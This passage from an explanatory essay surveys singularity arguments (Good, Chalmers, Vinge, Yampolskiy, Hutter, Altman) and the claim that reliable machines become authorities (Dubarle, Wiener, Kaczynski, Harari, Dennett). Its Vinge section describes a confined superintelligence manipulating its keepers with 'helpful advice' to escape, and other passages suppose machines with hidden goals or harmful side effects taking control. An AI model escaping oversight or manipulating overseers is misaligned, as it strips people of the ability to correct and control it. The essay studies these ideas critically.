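Good later changed his mind about the outcome. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines' takeover. This change did not require him to give up any step of the argument, since none of the steps concerns what the machines would do with their intelligence.

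### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each of his three premises applies only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing prevents people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

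| Premise | Time allowed | Main support | How a critic could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | Centuries | Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to do it faster | Evolution may have needed enormous luck, or the brain may use processes that nobody can reproduce |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+ | Decades | Engineers can usually improve a method that has just worked | Human intelligence may be close to the limit of what people can create |
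| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | Decades | Good's argument | Each improvement may make the next one smaller |

Chalmers's second premise depends on how engineers build the first AI. Copying a human brain in software would not be enough, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning, in which a program improves by training on examples, is different because engineers can improve the learning method or extend the training. Chalmers wrote in 2010, before anyone knew which route would succeed. The leading systems today come from machine learning, which makes his premise easier to accept now.

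The crucial third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that a more intelligent system is better at designing intelligent systems by at least the same proportion. Suppose people can build a system with δ times their own ability, where δ is greater than 1. The thesis implies that this system can build one with at least δ² times human ability, the next has at least δ³ times, and the *n*th has at least δⁿ times. If every gain is 10%, the 49th system exceeds 100 times human ability. But if a 10% gain leads to one of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. Both series fit Good's four steps, because every machine in them designs a better one.

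Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection of this kind, but thinks the thesis plausible. He argues that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This comparison shows that talent matters at one moment in a field's history, but not that the fiftieth improvement will come as easily as the first, after designers have used up the obvious ideas. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the defences offered by Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom rest on growth assumptions without enough support. The size of successive gains has to be measured in AI research and can't be derived from a definition of intelligence.

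Some critics deny that "intelligence" names a single quantity. Chalmers answers that the argument needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and other abilities that increase with it. Which abilities would increase is an open question. Skill at science might well rise with skill at programming, but wisdom might not. This also matters for the oracle prediction, because an explosion in programming ability would not by itself give people a reason to consult the machine about politics or how to live.

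Chalmers sorts the defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are circumstances such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters are choices: people might not want to build AI+ or might actively prevent it, and an AI+ might decline to create its successor. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop an explosion, but far from certain to do so. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

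In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2011) considered the probabilities in a similar chain. The first is that human-level machines will exist within a century, the second that they will rapidly improve themselves if they exist, and the third that the world will become unrecognisable if they do. He thought a reasonable person could choose anything from 10% to 90% for each of the first two and from 20% to 90% for the third, which multiply to between 0.2% and just over 70%. Someone who now takes the first step for granted still gets a range of 2% to 81%, so most of the disagreement is about the two later steps.

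### Vinge's four routes

Vinge accepted Good's account of a runaway but thought Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. An ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also described more ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become linked with computers closely enough to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and the steady progress of hardware was the main basis for his prediction that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030.

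Two of these routes produce more intelligent people. Vinge called the use of computers to extend human thinking "intelligence amplification". He thought it was probably easier than pure AI, since engineers could build on a mind that already works. He had hoped it would also be safer but could not convince himself. He worried that a few enhanced people might form a sinister elite, with competitive instincts that a machine built from scratch need not have.

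Vinge's argument for speed is an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to a problem about as fast as natural selection allows, so they die when an experiment fails. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations even faster would be as large a break with the human past as humans were with the animal past. The economist Robin Hanson replied that even if faster processors speed up progress, Vinge's dates don't follow until someone specifies by how much. Thinking faster also doesn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow.

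In 1998, Vinge suggested why the singularity might never come. Under his "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software would rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubled every year, software's effectiveness would then grow by the same fixed amount each year, so ever more powerful computers would not bring runaway progress. Vinge offered this law as the explanation that analysts in 2050 might give if the singularity had not happened, without claiming that it was true. He said it would be evidence against the law if engineers built their largest systems by methods closer to biology than to ordinary programming. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, fit that description rather well.

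Vinge doubted that anyone could contain the runaway once it started. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Good, by contrast, had expected people to learn from the machine's advice how to control it.

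### Predicting a greater mind

Vinge's claim that the future becomes unknowable began with the experience of science-fiction writers, who found that careful extrapolation now ran into "an opaque wall". The usual argument for the claim is that a lesser mind cannot predict what a greater one will choose. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents this as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be equally intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

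The proof shows at most that nobody can predict *every* decision, which is weaker than its conclusion seems to be. Many decisions may still be predictable. A beginner at chess, for example, can often see that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Predicting a decision also does not always require equal intelligence, since an engineer can run a copy of the program on the same problem and see its answer. Yampolskiy accepts part of this, saying that unpredictability does not rule out statistical forecasts that do better than chance.

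People could expect Deep Blue to win without foreseeing its moves. Under the standard Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and a player rated 800 points above should score 99%. As the gap widens, the stronger player's moves become harder for the opponent to foresee, while the result becomes easier for anyone to predict. Writers on AI safety use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this state, in which we are less confident about what a cleverer agent will do but more confident about where it will end up. If superior intelligence made everything about the future unknowable, outcomes should become harder to predict too.

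Spectators can predict the result because they know the chess program's goal, but they may not know a superintelligence's goal. Yampolskiy also argues that there are countless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, most of them with harmful side effects. The rules of chess confine the program to the board, so its opponent risks only losing the game. But a machine asked to eliminate a disease might develop a vaccine, or it might achieve the same result by locking up everyone who could catch it.

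In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom thought that even the period after a singularity would be partly predictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing superintelligences to obey the economics of rational agents. He added that because people will create the first superintelligence, anyone who knew its creators' values could predict roughly what kind of world it would make. This last forecast is the most informative but also the least secure, because it fails if the creators fail to give the machine the values they intended. Yampolskiy also quotes Nielsen, who pointed out that the laws of physics exclude some futures regardless of what anyone wants.

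Ignorance of the machine's goals and of the options open to it limits prediction more than the gap in intelligence itself does. Careful work on goals could reduce the first kind of ignorance, but the second is harder to reduce because a superior mind may know facts about the world that nobody else has discovered. People in the tenth century, for example, could not have guarded against twentieth-century weapons, even though both groups were human.

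Vinge softened his position when critics challenged him in 1998. He noted that most of them objected to unknowability, whereas people he had talked to before had usually doubted that machines could match humans at all. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer. He kept the strong claim as an intuition and defended a milder one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Ten years later, in an interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he still compared people to a goldfish that cannot understand a conversation. But people, unlike goldfish, can follow explanations of many things that they could never have worked out.

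### Outside and inside an explosion

The same interview includes a different kind of objection, from Hans Moravec. When Vinge used the word "singularity" at a conference in 1982, Moravec told him that he agreed with everything except the word. Moravec said that someone taking part would find the transition smooth, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". On this view, the horizon depends on where the observer stands and recedes as the observer advances.

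In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster, watched by ordinary humans. In what he calls an inward explosion, the machines turn a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers. At first the humans can record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they fall further behind. Eventually they can measure only coarse physical properties, such as heat, and may no longer recognise the process as intelligent. In an outward explosion, the machines convert more and more matter into computers, and the humans have to compete for it or flee.

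Nothing would seem to the participants to have changed if everything in their world sped up equally, including their own thoughts. Their society would develop new inventions, fashions and arts, as human societies do. Hutter therefore asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither outsiders nor participants can observe one. The puzzle is a good one for increases in speed alone, but it is less convincing for increases in intelligence, since participants could notice that they were solving problems they couldn't solve before.

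Hutter supports his view that outsiders could not understand what was happening with a result from information theory. Perfectly compressed data look like random noise, and an efficient society would have good reasons to compress its data. But an eavesdropper who hears only noise on an encrypted telephone call can still see whether the two speakers meet the next morning. Similarly, outsiders who understood none of the machines' messages could still observe factories, medicines and weapons. In describing the outward explosion, Hutter himself makes a fairly definite prediction about the period that outsiders supposedly cannot understand.

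He doubts, though, that ordinary humans could keep following Moravec's curve. A biological brain has limited capacity, so if it were joined to a computer, only the artificial part could keep growing, and the biological part would eventually become superfluous. A person might be able to follow the curve all the way, but would have to become mostly machine to do so.

### Claims that it has begun

Sam Altman of OpenAI has described the timing of the singularity in three different ways. In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. In July 2026, he remarked that "we are now in the singularity". On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

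Taken literally, Altman's statements place the event first in the past and then in the future. They are easier to reconcile if he was talking about different things. The 2025 essay described researchers already using AI to help build better AI, while daily life changed surprisingly little. It also included forecasts for the next two years, which would make no sense beyond a horizon of Vinge's kind. In July he described a continuing exponential. In December he discussed full recursive self-improvement, which he described as a button that people had not yet pushed, and he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if they did.

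In January 2026, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, declared on X that we had entered the singularity. He was replying to a software founder who had written more code for his own projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. That is a striking gain in one person's output, but it falls well short of the event Good or Vinge described, because a programmer working much faster with AI still decides what to build.

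In his December interview, Altman said that governments would need to cap the intelligence of AI models at a level where "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He added that things people cannot understand may also be harder for them to control. His proposal amounts to a policy based on Vinge's horizon. If people lose the ability to predict the future once machines are far enough ahead, they can keep it by not letting machines get that far. Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said the conclusion was hard for him to accept.

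Such a limit would be difficult to define. Chalmers's point about separate abilities applies here, since a model can be far better than people at mathematics and worse at other work. A regulator would have to decide which ability to cap. Predicting a machine's behavior also depends on knowing its goals, so a model of human intelligence with hidden goals could be harder to predict than a more intelligent one whose goals people understood. Still, a smaller gap between people and machines would give people a better chance of checking a machine's plans before it acted on them, which would be a substantial benefit to anyone worried about side effects.

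In Chalmers's terms, the limit would be a motivational defeater, a deliberate choice not to use an ability that people have. Vinge, the officers at West Point and, in 1998, Good all doubted that such a choice could last under competition. Vinge wrote that a law against the technology "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Altman, who runs one of the competing companies, asked for governments to impose the limit, which matters because a company that held back alone would fall behind. He does not expect the limit to last forever, because he thinks people will get smarter too. If Hutter is right about the biological brain, people could keep pace for long only by adding more and more machinery to themselves.

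## The argument that machines which reduce uncertainty will become an authority

Good thought people would consult an ultraintelligent machine because it would understand almost everything better than they did. The argument for machine authority needs much less. It requires only a machine that answers some question more reliably than the people who have to act on the answer, and a pocket calculator already does that for long division. Various writers have supplied parts of the argument since 1948, and the parts fit together in five steps:

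1. People who must act under uncertainty look for a source that will reduce it. This is an empirical claim that hardly anyone disputes.
2. Machines come to answer more and more questions better than people can. This is empirical too, and may hold for some kinds of question but not others.
3. Someone who wants the right answer, and knows that the machine is the more reliable source on the question at hand, does better by adopting its answer. This step is logical, because it follows from its own conditions by arithmetic.
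4. Habit, competition and lost skill turn deference into dependence, until people cannot decide without the machine. This is empirical.
5. The machine's answer becomes the standard by which people judge all other answers, including their own. This is also empirical, and depends on courts, employers and schools as much as on machines.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Almost everyone defers to a calculator, yet schools still teach arithmetic by hand because adults want children to understand it. The fifth step goes further, since a person who merely defers to a machine still thinks it could be wrong. Once the machine becomes the standard, people stop asking whether it is right, because they define the right answer as the one it gives.

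### A worked example

Suppose a driver must choose between two roads, and before any advice each is equally likely to be faster. The driver chooses correctly 60% of the time, and a machine chooses correctly 80% of the time whether or not the driver is right. Out of 100 such choices, both will be right on 48, the machine alone on 32, the driver alone on 12, and neither on 8.

The two disagree on 44 choices, and the machine is right on 32 of those, or 73%. If the machine's accuracy rises to 95%, they disagree on 41 choices and the machine is right on 38, or 93%. A driver who wants the faster road should therefore take the machine's road whenever the two disagree. Since they choose the same road when they agree, the driver always takes the machine's road, and the driver's own opinion affects only how confident to be in it.

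Information theory, which the American engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If one answer to a yes-or-no question has probability p, the uncertainty is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits. For p = 0.95 it gives 0.29.

| Machine's accuracy | Machine right when the two disagree | Both right when they agree | Bits left after the machine's answer | Bits left after both answers |
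|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 69% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 73% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 93% | 97% | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The driver's judgement alone removes only 0.03 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty, while the 80% machine removes 0.28, almost ten times as much. Adding the driver's judgement to the 80% machine's removes another 0.02 bits, and adding it to the 95% machine's removes less than 0.01.

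One person's opinion is too weak to change the answer, but several together may be enough. The odds that the 80% machine is right are 4 to 1, and the odds for a person who is right 60% of the time are 1.5 to 1. If the opinions are independent, the odds multiply. Four people who all disagree with the machine therefore outweigh it, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. It would take eight people to outweigh the 95% machine.

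### Where the arithmetic fails

Correlated errors weaken the third step less than one might expect. If the driver and the machine tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both use the same outdated map, the machine is still right in most disagreements. It is right more often overall, and the choices both get right add equally to each score, so its advantage must come from the choices on which they differ. But agreement no longer confirms anything. In the extreme case, the 80% machine is right whenever the driver is. Out of 100 choices, both are then right on 60 and wrong on 20, so when they agree they are right only 75% of the time, and their agreement should make the driver slightly less confident in the machine's answer.

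The damage is greater when many people consult the same machine, so a good reason for each person to defer is not necessarily a good reason for a whole society to defer to one source. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, independently, then by Condorcet's theorem their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of one machine that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes much more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time because everyone makes the same mistakes. Even a machine that is right 95% of the time would make the majority less accurate. Real voters already share many errors, so the real loss would be smaller.

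The third step also assumes that people know how accurate the machine is on the question at hand. Its average accuracy can mislead them. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time on common questions, which make up four-fifths of the total, and 40% of the time on unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A person who is right 60% of the time on both kinds should overrule it on the unusual questions, which would raise the combined accuracy to 84%. But this works only if the person can tell which questions are unusual, and the machine may answer both kinds in the same confident tone.

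People learn how accurate a source is mainly by seeing how its answers turn out. A driver who follows a machine's directions finds out within the hour whether they were right, but a bank that refuses a loan on a machine's advice never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank's records can therefore make the machine look more accurate than it is.

Questions of value are harder still. If someone asks whether to leave a good job to care for a parent, it isn't clear what a machine that was right 80% of the time would be right about. It might predict what the person will do, whether they will be glad of it in ten years, or what most thoughtful people would advise. These can differ, and deciding which should count is itself a question of value that more accurate predictions don't settle.

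### Dubarle's machine for governing

In December 1948, when hardly any electronic computers existed, the French Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle applied much of this reasoning to the state in a review of *Cybernetics*. The book, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, proposed a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle, a theologian with a strong interest in logic, published his review in *Le Monde* less than ten weeks after the book came out, as Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner*, a study of early French distrust of computers. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a polemic against government by computer, reprints the review in full.

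Dubarle was impressed that the new machines could compute a shell's path in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled person needed at least two days. But he was more interested in machines that gather information and make decisions. Anti-aircraft predictors already estimated where a pilot who knew he was under fire would most probably be a moment later, and a machine that played decent chess seemed feasible. Dubarle imagined extending these abilities to a "machine à gouverner", a machine for governing. It would collect figures on production and markets, take account of the average psychology of the population and the measures available to the government, and predict how events would most probably develop.

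He understood that human affairs don't have exact values, so the machine would have to reason with probabilities. He thought this would complicate the task without making it impossible. To show that the machine could also choose the best action, he turned to the theory of games, von Neumann's mathematical analysis of how players with competing aims should act. He compared government to a game with many players and incomplete rules. The machine would make the state the shrewdest player in each part of the game and the sole coordinator of the whole. Other players would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state would not need to use force.

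Dubarle then gave a reason to doubt that the machine would work. The rules of the human game change during play because the players react to each result. He cited the Gallup poll, which had just wrongly predicted that Harry Truman would lose the US presidential election. As far as he could judge, predictions could stay stable only if most of the players were unaware of what was going on, so that better-informed players could exploit them, or if most were willing to leave their decisions to one or a few leaders.

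The second condition is deference. In the five-step argument, people defer because the machine is accurate, but in Dubarle's account a machine for governing is accurate only if people already defer to it or don't notice it. A state could therefore impose the machine's authority first and point to its accuracy afterwards, since people who follow a plan make its forecasts come true. Researchers now use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes what it predicts because people act on it.

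Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted Dubarle at length and agreed that the prospect was dangerous. He feared that a person or group would use such machines to "increase their control over the rest of the human race", or that leaders would govern by methods so mechanical that they might as well have come from a machine. This fear was close to Dubarle's, whose machine also served a state. Wiener thought the machines were far too crude to take control by themselves. They could not yet cope with the wide range of human behavior, so one could dominate only a society whose members had become almost alike.

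He also questioned what people would be deferring to. Americans, he wrote, had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be, and so would accept a machine's skilful decisions without asking about the principles behind them. He compared a decision machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money in the form of compensation for his son's death at work. He compared a machine that can learn to a genie released from a bottle, which need not decide as its owner would. For the third step, this means that a machine can be highly reliable at a task and still give a bad answer, because the task was not quite what the person wanted.

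Wiener applied the same warning to government offices, armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood. People deferred to systems they could not check long before computers existed. A citizen who receives a decision from a large ministry, for example, may not find anyone who can explain all of it.

*Le Monde* returned to the subject in 1980, when Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, reported that automated files held the average French person's details two hundred times. Kalfon argued that governing machines make their owners more efficient but no wiser, and that people who hide behind a machine's decision give up their freedom. Pièces et main d'œuvre think the prediction came true in 2021, when people in France had to scan a code on their phones to enter public places and a green or red signal determined whether they could. That example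 is closer to Wiener's fear than to Dubarle's machine, because ministers made the rule and the phone only applied it.

Dubarle's warning may have had an unintended effect. Triclot argues that the French came to understand the computer largely as Dubarle's governing machine without the dangers he had warned of, a device for managing organisations rationally. Dubarle moved in the same circles as the new planners. In the early 1960s he sat on the terminology committee of the French society for operational research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations efficiently.

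### Drifting into dependence

In 1998, Kurzweil gave Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, part of his forthcoming book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) reprinted the passage that troubled him most. Readers of the book learn only on the next page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. He showed it to friends and watched their reactions when they learned who had written it.

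Kaczynski expects people to "drift into a position of such dependence" on machines that they have to accept whatever the machines decide. He doesn't expect machines to seize power or people to hand it over deliberately. As society becomes more complicated and machines more intelligent, people leave more decisions to the machines because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently, and by then, he writes, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

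The passage covers the second, third and fourth steps, and it describes both forms of dependence. People lose the ability to decide because the decisions have become too complex, and they can no longer choose to stop using the system because they would not survive without it. Both losses can happen without anyone making a mistake, since each decision to rely on the machine may be an improvement and none has to look like giving up control. Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whom Joy consulted about Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with robots, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis may have meant this as reassurance, but Kaczynski's argument relies on the change being gradual.

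Kaczynski's reasons don't fully support his conclusion. A modern city cannot survive for long without electricity, but its residents don't have to accept every decision of the power company. They can regulate it, replace its managers or connect to another supplier. People who depend on a system have to obey it only if they can neither change how it works nor switch to a rival. That could happen if the machines became too complex for anyone to understand well enough to correct, but Kaczynski assumes it will happen without showing that it must.

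Kaczynski also considers the possibility that people keep control. In that case, he expects a small elite to control the large systems and no longer need everyone else's labour. This is close to Wiener's fear. Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on politics as well as on how clever the machines are.

Joy himself worried more about technology that can copy itself. Robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might multiply out of control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also quoted Moravec's prediction that robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Competition would cause that disaster whether or not people asked robots for advice, so it has little to do with an oracle.

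### Harari's oracle, agent and sovereign

The historian Yuval Noah Harari sees machine authority as the third stage in the history of authority. In medieval Europe, people looked to God and scripture for answers. Over the last few centuries, humanists taught people to consult their own feelings, as voters, customers and lovers. In *Homo Deus*, a talk with the same title as his book, Harari (2017) argued that authority may now shift to data and the algorithms that process it, and called this worldview "dataism". He gave the example of an e-reader that records which pages a person reads quickly and where they give up. With sensors on the reader's body, it could also record how each sentence affected their blood pressure. Amazon could then recommend books, and later perhaps a course of study, a partner or a candidate to vote for.

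Harari said the algorithm "will not have to be perfect", only better than the average human. He thought that was a low bar, since people make terrible mistakes in the most important decisions of their lives. This standard is slightly wrong, because the machine has to be more accurate than the person who would defer to it. In the worked example, a taxi driver with thirty years' experience gains nothing from a machine that is only better than the average driver. But most people have no special skill at most of the decisions they face, so a better-than-average machine would still give many of them a reason to defer.

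Harari's best example is navigation. A driver wants to turn right, but Google Maps directs them left because of a traffic jam. By following the app, the driver arrives on time instead of getting stuck. After a few such trips the driver stops consulting instinct, and Harari said that many people now have no idea where they are if something happens to their phone. The example shows deference, habit and lost skill in one familiar activity. It is also unusually favourable to his argument, because drivers quickly find out whether the advice was good. People choose a spouse or a career only a few times and never see how the alternative would have turned out.

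In the book, Harari suggests that algorithms, once they become "all-knowing oracles", may "evolve into agents and finally into sovereigns", as quoted in Chace's review, *Week Three*. Shortform's guide to the book, *AI, Humanity, and the Future of the Species*, explains the three stages with a navigation app. As an oracle, the app recommends a route that the driver may ignore. As an agent, it steers a self-driving car to a destination the passenger has chosen. As a sovereign, it detects a jam on one road and sends only half the drivers to the other, so that the second road doesn't jam as well.

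To reach the last stage, the app needs enough users, not a will of its own or much more intelligence. An app with ten users can send all of them to the empty road, but if most drivers in a city use it, the same advice would fill the road within minutes. The app then has to divide drivers among the roads, much as Dubarle's state coordinates the players. Drivers began to follow it because it gave them their fastest route, but it now gives some of them the route that keeps traffic moving. Those drivers may still gain from a well-run city, but they no longer have their original reason for deferring, which was that the machine is more likely to be right about their own question.

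An app that allocates roads has power, but it would be "sovereign" only if nobody could overrule it. A city council could order it to keep traffic away from a school, and drivers could delete the app.

Harari's claim that algorithms will know people better than they know themselves is also hard to apply to values. Shortform describes an experiment in which Facebook users filled in a questionnaire and a program guessed their answers from their likes. With 300 likes, the program guessed better than the users' spouses. But it was scored against the users' own answers, so it could at best match their knowledge of themselves. Harari needs a different measure, and he suggests one when he says that people regret their choices ten years later. A machine's advice might reduce regret, but following it for ten years may also change what people regret.

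Chace retells another of Harari's examples, in which someone makes a New Year's resolution to eat less and exercise daily. A week later, the person wants to skip a workout and asks a digital assistant for television and a pizza instead. Perfect information about the person would show that they want both. The assistant would still have to decide which wish to obey, and either choice would settle a question of value on the person's behalf.

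Harari ended his talk by saying that these were possibilities, not forecasts. He pointed out that North and South Korea had access to the same electricity and used it very differently. He therefore doesn't claim that the fourth and fifth steps must happen, and people who quote him as a prophet of machine rule leave out that qualification.

### Authority without accuracy

In Noema's *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, an interview with *The WorldPost*, Harari said there is "a good chance" that the supreme authority of algorithms will be just a myth, but that people will believe it and voluntarily grant algorithms that authority anyway. He gave the example of a company that rejects a job applicant based on its algorithm's output. The managers cannot explain the decision, and say that if they could judge applicants well themselves, they wouldn't need the algorithm.

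On this view, the conclusion can follow without the argument's second step, because people want relief from uncertainty and a confident answer provides it whether or not it is correct. In the worked example, a driver who believed the machine was right 95% of the time would feel little uncertainty, even if the machine was right only half the time and so left the full bit of uncertainty in place.

Jeff DeGraff, who teaches management at the University of Michigan, suggests why people might trust a machine in this way. In *The Oracle Paradox*, published in Psychology Today, he argues that rational systems with great authority, which most people cannot understand, recreate the social and psychological conditions of mysticism, and that people receive their answers like prophecy. The paradox is that greater rationality brings back the sense of mystery that Enlightenment thinkers expected reason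 to remove. One of his examples is a machine that recommends who should get a loan, which patient to treat first or which military target is the greatest threat. Its advice may be statistically better than a human's, but many of the people who use the system cannot follow its reasoning.

The support for this is thin. DeGraff points to the revival of astrology and to young converts to ancient forms of worship, but loneliness or distrust of institutions could explain both without AI. Most people also cannot explain how an aircraft stays up, yet they don't revere pilots. The argument would be stronger if it claimed that people are awed by answers that even experts cannot explain. Aircraft engineers can explain lift, but the developers of a large neural network often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

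DeGraff also thinks that people who cannot see how a system works may drift towards conspiracy theories as well as blind trust. This is a problem for the five-step argument, in which accuracy leads to deference. If people defer to a machine because of its good record, as in Harari's navigation example, their trust in an accurate machine should grow with use, whether or not anyone explains how it works. But if they defer because they don't understand it, as DeGraff suggests, a clear explanation should make them treat it more like an ordinary tool. Experiments on how people use machine advice can test these predictions.

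In *'A dangerous proposition'*, the sociologist Mona Sloane also compares predictive AI systems with the oracles of ancient Greece, and argues that the systems' predictions now shape how people work, love and get access to resources. The comparison works best for people who ask a machine for advice. A Greek who wanted a prophecy travelled to Delphi and asked for one, but a loan applicant usually hasn't asked for a prediction. The bank asks for it and trusts it, so the applicant has to live with the result without having deferred to the machine.

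### Dennett's alternative to the singularity

Dennett accepted most of the argument for dependence but considered the singularity a distraction. He thought superintelligence was possible in principle, but that the task was "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult than the cheerleaders have claimed" (quoted in Maden, *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, 2024). In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he argued that people were about to hand control of civilisation to machines that cannot think, long before any machine was clever enough to take it.

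Dennett called the process insidious because each step "makes good local sense". It would be foolish to do large sums on paper when a calculator is faster and almost perfectly reliable, or to memorise train timetables that are on one's phone. Medicine shows how the fifth step could happen. If a program such as IBM's Watson, which had beaten television quiz champions, became better than doctors at diagnosis, Dennett thought doctors would have a moral duty to use it, and that a doctor who defied it would be "asking for a malpractice suit". The machine's answer would then be the standard of care against which a court judged the doctor. A doctor with excellent reasons to disagree in a particular case would have to defend them at personal risk, while one who followed a mistaken machine would have an easy defence.

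Dennett saw nothing wrong with giving machines the drudgery of thought, as long as people did not deceive themselves about what the machines understood and kept their own skills. He doubted that people would meet either condition. They had credited even ELIZA, a simple 1960s conversation program, with understanding, so they would always be tempted to ask machines for more than they were designed to do. People also tend to lose skills they stop using. He thought society had become so dependent on the internet that a crash could cause enough panic to destroy society within days.

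Dennett says both that diagnostic machines may be more reliable than any doctor and that the danger is giving "clueless" machines authority beyond their competence. These views are consistent because a machine's competence is limited to particular tasks, while its reputation spreads more easily. A program that has been right about a thousand X-rays gains a reputation for being right about medicine. The machine described earlier did well on common questions and badly on unusual ones. A person who trusts its 80% average will also trust its answers to the unusual questions, which are usually wrong.

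"Clueless" is a poor description of AI systems that can now outdo experts at difficult intellectual work, and Dennett underestimated how soon machines would get there. Their greater ability makes some of the trust he feared more reasonable, but it also makes their limits harder to see. A calculator's limits are obvious because it only does calculations. A chatbot answers a question about whether to get married as fluently as it does a sum, so its users get little warning when they move from a subject it handles very well to one it doesn't.

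As remedies, he wanted people to ridicule machines with needlessly human voices and users to make it fashionable to find machines' flaws, Maden reports. Advertisers would have to list a program's known shortcomings, as drug companies list side effects, and creators who deliberately hid those shortcomings by making a program pass for a person would go to jail. These measures would all help people judge where a machine is reliable, which the third step requires. They would do less to preserve skills, because a doctor who knows exactly how good the machine is may have even less reason to practise without it.

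### Which singularity writers make the oracle claim

I. J. Good, who wrote of "futuristic oracles", is the clearest example of someone who predicted both an intelligence explosion and a machine oracle. Harari also connects the two predictions. When Noema's interviewer asked about the singularity, he said that dataism was "very close" to it. He defined the singularity much as Vinge did, as the point beyond which imagination fails. But he presents rule by algorithms as a possibility.

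Several people who made the oracle claim, or part of it, didn't predict a singularity. Dubarle and Wiener wrote before the idea had a name, and Dennett rejected it. In his passage, Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, but he doesn't describe an intelligence explosion or give a date.

The claim is harder to attribute to the people best known for predicting the singularity. Ulam's report of his conversation with von Neumann doesn't mention thinking machines, and the confined machine in Vinge's example gives advice only to escape. Kurzweil mainly expects people to merge with their machines, which would leave no outside authority for them to obey. His book does include the famous passage about dependence, but he is quoting Kaczynski, whom he doesn't name until the next page, so a reader could easily mistake the words for Kurzweil's.

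## The view that the singularity is prophecy rather than forecast

Critics such as Modis and Thorstad reject the singularity by disputing its curves or its premises. Other sceptics think this treats the idea too respectfully, because they regard it as a prophecy that people believe for reasons that have little to do with evidence. They argue that nothing could refute it, that it copies religious belief, that it benefits the people who make it, and that it rests on imagination. These objections are independent of one another, and some are much stronger than others.

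### No agreed threshold

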